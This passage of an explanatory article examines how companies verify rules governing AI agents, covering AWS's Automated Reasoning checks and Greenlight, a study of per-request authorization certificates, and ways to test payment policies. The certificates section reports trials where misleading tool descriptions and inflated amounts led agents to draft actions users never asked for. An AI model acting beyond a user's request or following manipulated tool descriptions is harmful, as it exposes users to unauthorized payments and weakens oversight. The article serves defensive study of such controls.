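AWS advertises a much higher figure for a related product. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) introduced Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. In the main example, a bank uses them to check what an assistant tells customers about mortgages. The announcement doesn't explain how AWS measured the 99%.

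The figure is about answers, not how well AWS turns English policies into formal ones. The product converts the company's document into logical rules once. Then, for every conversation, it converts the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into logic, and a solver compares them with the rules. AWS's later post *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* says the product is up to 99 percent accurate "on unambiguous translations" from ordinary language into logic, so the figure doesn't cover ambiguous answers.

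A perfect score could also leave a wrong rule undetected. If the document requires a 10 percent down payment on a mortgage but the translation says 20 percent, the solver can compare every answer with the 20 percent rule without making a mistake.

AWS offers help with the first translation. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a report links each rule to the lines of the document it came from. Customers can also write test questions with expected results. Since June 2026, the product has been able to propose changes that would make a policy pass its failed tests, and a person has to approve each change. These changes can fix only errors that a test exposes, and if a test is wrong, the product may propose a wrong rule to satisfy it.

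### Certificates for one request

A correct standing policy can still allow more than the user asked for in a particular request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (June 2026) tries to prevent this by having a server turn each request into a short-lived certificate. The certificate lists the kinds of action the user wanted, such as reading or creating, and sets limits on records and amounts. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the server should refuse a call that creates one for 2,350.

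Every call must also pass the standing policy, so a faulty certificate can't widen the agent's permissions. Whether the certificate matches the request depends instead on how a language model interprets the user's words.

Three open-weight models went through 306 trials, 198 of which involved an attack or an ambiguous request. In 40 of those 198, the system accepted something the user hadn't asked for. The rate ranged from 9 to 27 percent, depending on the model. All 40 stopped as drafts awaiting review, and none took effect.

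In 24 of the 40 cases, the call inflated an amount and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description made a harmful action look like creating a record. In a related test, the models identified the general kind of action 73 to 85 percent of the time but got the limits on records right only 18 to 58 percent of the time. The paper concludes that the main obstacle is making the certificates precise enough. The models tested were not the strongest of 2026, and better ones would probably make fewer such errors.

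Safety also greatly limited legitimate work. None of the 108 legitimate trials finished without review, and only 36 produced a usable draft. When the researchers rescored the recorded runs under stricter rules for limits, the unsafe drafts disappeared, but the usable ones fell from 36 to 15. Relying on a person to catch the unsafe drafts is also risky, because people readily approve prompts.

### Rules that nobody has written down

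The analyst Frank Dickson told CBINEWS that most companies keep their policies in binders, in the heads of a few experienced employees, or in unrecorded exceptions. Dickson thinks turning these into formal rules is harder than analysing the rules afterwards, and adds that mathematics can show that Greenlight's rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst, raised two related problems in the same report. The security, legal, communications and finance departments may all want a say in the rules, so they have to agree on them first. Some instructions are also hard to state as formal rules. A finance department can set a limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers.

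AWS seems to recognise some of this. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that at the launch, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, asked the consultancies that install AWS products to contribute their knowledge of customers' businesses. Greenlight lets customers write rules in ordinary language, but they may still need to pay someone to work out what the rules should be.

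### Testing a policy before an agent does

Since nobody can prove that a policy matches what people want, the practical question is which mistakes each kind of test can find.

Counterexamples are good at exposing rules that are too permissive. When the solver shows Ana that her rule allows a payment of −5 euros, she can see the mistake immediately. A tool that checks several calls together might show her two payments of 450 euros to Acme on the same day, which could remind her of split invoices. But a counterexample can contain only the fields defined in the policy. For the forged invoice, the solver would display a payment of 480 euros to an approved supplier, with 1,300 euros already spent. Ana would see an ordinary payment, because no field records whether the order was real.

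Comparing two versions of a policy catches side effects. When Ana adds her conditions about orders, the solver should find no request that the new rule allows and the old one refused. If it finds one, someone has made a mistake. The comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions share, such as placing the limit on payments instead of invoices. It also can't show that changed circumstances have made a policy out of date, because it compares only the texts.

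Replaying recorded calls works best for finding rules that are too strict. If Ana ran her new rule on last year's payments, she would find the rejected electricity bills within minutes. Dickson recommends a similar trial for Greenlight, in which new rules at first only log what they would have blocked. However, a replay can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. The agent might ask for confirmation and carry on, so a replay can make a workable rule look worse than it is. A replay also contains only what has already happened, and undiscovered frauds will count as legitimate payments that the new rule should allow.

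Templates help with omissions, because they let a company benefit from other people's bad experiences. An accountant who had seen many frauds would include checks on orders, deliveries and duplicate invoices in a standard payment rule, and Ana would only fill in the limits. The people who write the template can also afford a more thorough review than a small company could. A template won't fit every business, though, and a mistake in a popular one would affect everyone who uses it.

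Double translation is meant to catch mistakes in translating rules from English into logic. Two people or models translate the same rule separately, and a solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. If one translator limits each payment to 500 euros and the other limits each invoice to that amount, the solver will find the two payments of 450 euros, provided both versions can refer to invoices. Someone then has to ask Ana which version she meant.

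If each translator were wrong 34 percent of the time, as in the direct test of Cedar policies, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 12 percent of the time. Even then, their translations would often differ, and the solver would detect the difference. But translators' errors, like those of two proof checkers, are rarely independent. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Two language models trained on similar text may well share misreadings too. The solver should also compare the complete rules instead of a few decisions, since two different rules can give the same decision in every case tested. If Ana's English version of the rule is wrong, two faithful translations will contain the same mistake, and comparing them won't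 reveal it.

Scheduled reviews help more with outdated rules than a solver does. For example, the finance office could let each supplier's approval expire after a year unless someone renews it. Dickson suggests giving every rule a named owner, as companies do for firewall rules, and keeping a person involved in any irreversible action until people have some reason to trust the rules. To judge whether a price is reasonable, Ana will have to choose between a crude substitute, such as last year's price plus 10 percent, and a person's judgment.

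The clause about the partner network would pass all of these tests. It is consistent, it matches its author's intent exactly, and the firm could publish it as a template. To catch the problem, Ana's company would have to read the rule and recognise that it was paying for someone else's commission.
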